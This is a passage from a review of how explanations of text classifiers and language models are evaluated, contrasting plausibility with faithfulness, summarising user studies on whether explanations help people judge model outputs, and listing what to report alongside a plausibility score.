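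They show how this can happen in hard-selection models, where researchers usually call the selected words faithful because the component that predicts the label receives nothing else. But the selector could signal the label through the positions of the words, such as by choosing words near the start of a text for one label and near the end for another. Jacovi and Goldberg trained a separate classifier to predict a model's output from the positions alone. It was right on 69% of film reviews for the design by Lei and colleagues, compared with 50% for guessing, and on 41% of news articles, compared with 25%. This shows that the positions carry information about the label, but not that the model uses it.

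Training on human rationales can make the problem harder to see. In one of their examples, a reviewer finds a film about the history of Iran interesting but is disappointed that it is so short. A selector trained on human rationales could choose a label because of the word "Iran", then pass only "disappointed" to the second component. The highlighted word is plausible, and the second component did use it, but it hides the reason for the decision.

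Their solution is to have the model predict from the full text first, then search for words that alone lead it to the same prediction. Readers can then correctly take the highlights as evidence for a decision the model has already made, and judge for themselves whether that evidence is good. In this approach, plausibility is a judgement people make about the model after reading a faithful explanation. Someone who sees that a model relied on punctuation, for example, has good reason to ignore its advice.

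### Four combinations of plausibility and faithfulness

A developer who has measured both properties can draw different conclusions from each combination:

| Plausibility | Faithfulness | What the developer may conclude |
|---|---|---|
| High | High | The model relied on evidence that people accept for this label |
| High | Low | The explanation doesn't describe the model and may hide a fault |
| Low | High | The model relied on something that people didn't mark |
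| Low | Low | The explanation method has probably failed, and the model could be good or bad |

A label can be wrong even when its explanation is both highly plausible and highly faithful. Suppose a sarcastic review calls a film "a masterpiece of tedium", and a classifier labels the review positive because of the word "masterpiece". Someone looking for evidence that the review is positive would mark the same word.

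*A Theoretical Framework for AI Models Explainability with Application in Biomedicine* (2022) warns that explanations with high plausibility and low faithfulness are the most likely to deceive users. Developers shouldn't present such an explanation to users as an account of how the model works. They should also check the faithfulness test, since redundant evidence can give an accurate explanation a low faithfulness score.

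Low plausibility with high faithfulness is the most useful combination for finding faults. LIME exposed the newsgroup classifier's reliance on "Posting" this way, and planted shortcuts produce the same pattern. But unexpected evidence isn't always a fault. Jin and colleagues point out that a model might find a real link, not yet known to doctors, between a tumour's grade and tissue outside the tumour. To tell a discovery from a shortcut, the developer can test the model on data from another source, where a quirk of the original dataset is unlikely to appear.

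Without a faithfulness test, a developer can't tell an unreasonable model from a faulty explanation method. *Towards Transparent AI* (2025), a survey of explainable language models, also notes this problem. Wang and Wang go further and advise researchers not to claim that any explanation of a deep network is faithful, because nobody can confirm it directly. That advice seems too strict if the claim is only that an explanation passed a particular test, but the lack of direct confirmation is a good reason to use more than one test.

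### Do plausible explanations help people?

Plausible explanations can improve people's decisions without being faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg's earlier paper on faithfulness uses a thought experiment to test whether that benefit justifies using them. In it, a system highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when the model is wrong. Users would find the content words more convincing, so they would accept more right answers and reject more wrong ones, even though the highlights don't show how the model reached its answer.

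The imaginary system would also do very well on Jin and colleagues' goal, since its explanations are more plausible when the model is right. Jin and colleagues avoid this problem by also making faithfulness a minimum requirement. Building the system would also require knowing when the model is wrong, and developers who knew that could just warn users.

Real explanations are less helpful. For each question, Joshi and colleagues had five people answer, read a language model's explanation, and answer again. They counted an explanation as useful if it turned a wrong majority answer into a right one, and not useful if the majority answer was wrong afterwards. If people were right both times, the researchers couldn't tell whether the explanation had helped.

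| Dataset | Useful | Not useful | Right both times |
|---|---|---|---|
| StrategyQA | 18% | 35% | 47% |
| OBQA (science questions) | 15% | 55% | 30% |

The explanations came from GPT-3 and two versions of T5, so newer models would probably do better, but the weak link between usefulness and similarity to human-written explanations may persist. When similarity was measured with BERTScore, the correlation ratio, which runs from 0 to 1, was 0.041 on StrategyQA and 0.055 on OBQA. Even a false explanation could be useful. One helped people work out that Al Capone could have read works from the Harlem Renaissance, although it dated the movement to the late 1600s, more than two centuries too early.

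*Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2020) paired people with AI systems about as accurate as they were. Explanations improved the team's accuracy when the system was right and lowered it when the system was wrong, so the net gain was minimal. This fits Palta and colleagues' finding that arguments for wrong answers make those answers seem more likely.

In the study by Palod and colleagues, people judged a model's answers correctly 53.8% of the time with no explanation, 58.3% with a one-sided explanation, and 60.4% with either arguments on both sides or the model's full reasoning. Each group made only about 200 judgements, so even the largest gain could be due to chance. People rated the full reasoning and its summary as the least helpful for understanding how the model reached its answer, although the full reasoning tied for the highest accuracy. People's ratings of an explanation's helpfulness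 may therefore be a poor guide to how much it helps them.

People can also agree with each other about an explanation and still be wrong. In *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts* (2025), 80 participants tried to identify which parts of a model's reasoning text depended on which others. They were right 29% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. Even when a substantial majority chose the same answer, that answer was right only 40% of the time.

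Missing steps are especially hard to notice. *Critical or Compliant?* (2025) tested people on reasoning with deliberate errors. Participants both missed the error and relied heavily on the model in 27.5% of trials where the error was an omission, compared with 14.5% where it was a contradiction. Highlighted words may carry a similar risk, because readers can't easily tell what evidence has been left out.

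Explanations seem to help most when they contain a rule the model follows. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026), participants predicted a model's answer to a follow-up question before and after reading its explanation of an earlier answer. Some applied a rule from the explanation and predicted correctly. Others first predicted correctly, then changed their prediction because of a plausible detail that had no effect on the model's next answer.

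### From plausible to actionable explanations

In their July 2026 position paper, Herrewijnen and colleagues argue that researchers should also judge language models' self-explanations by whether they are actionable, meaning that they help people make informed decisions and act on them. They propose three uses and a way to test each:

| Use | Test |
|---|---|
| Putting a technical explanation into plain language | Do non-experts interpret it correctly and know when to ask for human review? |
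| Giving a decision-maker arguments to consider | Are decisions more accurate, and harmful ones rarer, than without the explanation? |
| Having several models argue for different views | Do groups consider more options and make better decisions? |

For example, a language model could list the evidence for and against each possible diagnosis and leave the decision to the doctor. The paper reports no experiments, so whether this would improve diagnoses is unknown.

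The main difficulty is faithfulness. Herrewijnen and colleagues say that nobody can safely act on an unfaithful explanation, but also that existing faithfulness tests don't suit self-explanations. If both claims are true, developers have no accepted way to show that a self-explanation is safe to act on. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* partly addresses this by testing whether explanations help predict a model's behaviour, which doesn't require deleting words from the input.

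The requirement also seems too strong for some of their own uses. A doctor can check an argument for a diagnosis against the patient's records, regardless of how the model produced it. Faithfulness matters much more to someone investigating why a model rejected a loan application, because a good argument for the rejection may have nothing to do with the real cause.

### What to report with a plausibility score

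Jacovi and Goldberg ask researchers to say explicitly whether they are evaluating plausibility or faithfulness. A plausibility score also needs enough detail for readers to interpret it:

- The exact measure, including how it picks words from a ranking, and preferably the code.
- Who marked the reference rationales, what instructions they followed, whether they had to mark all the evidence, and how the researchers merged their marks.
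- The scores of random words and of people on the same texts, using the same measure and the same kind of reference.
- Whether the comparison is between methods or between models. Jin and colleagues found only a moderate correlation between the plausibility of 12 methods on brain scans and on knee scans, so a ranking of methods may not carry over to another model or task.
- Separate scores for right and wrong predictions. For wrong ones, readers also need to know whether the reference supports the correct label or the label the model chose.
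- At least one faithfulness score for the same explanations, with its own random baseline.

*Evaluating Explainability* (2025), a framework for assessing explanations of AI systems, checks whether a method gives consistent explanations before checking whether they match human ones. This order can save work, because there is little point in asking whether people agree with a method's explanations if it highlights different regions each time someone makes a trivial change to an image.

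Jin and colleagues also suggest telling users how often a system gives plausible explanations for wrong predictions, just as developers report its error rate. A hospital choosing between two equally accurate systems could then pick the one whose mistakes are easier for doctors to notice.

Finally, the report's claims should match its evidence. *LLMs Should Not Yet Be Credited with Decision Explanation* recommends crediting a model with the strongest claim the evidence supports. A token F1 well above chance supports the claim that a method marks many of the words these annotators marked. To claim that the method's explanations help doctors catch a model's mistakes, researchers would have to test the explanations with doctors, on cases that include such mistakes.
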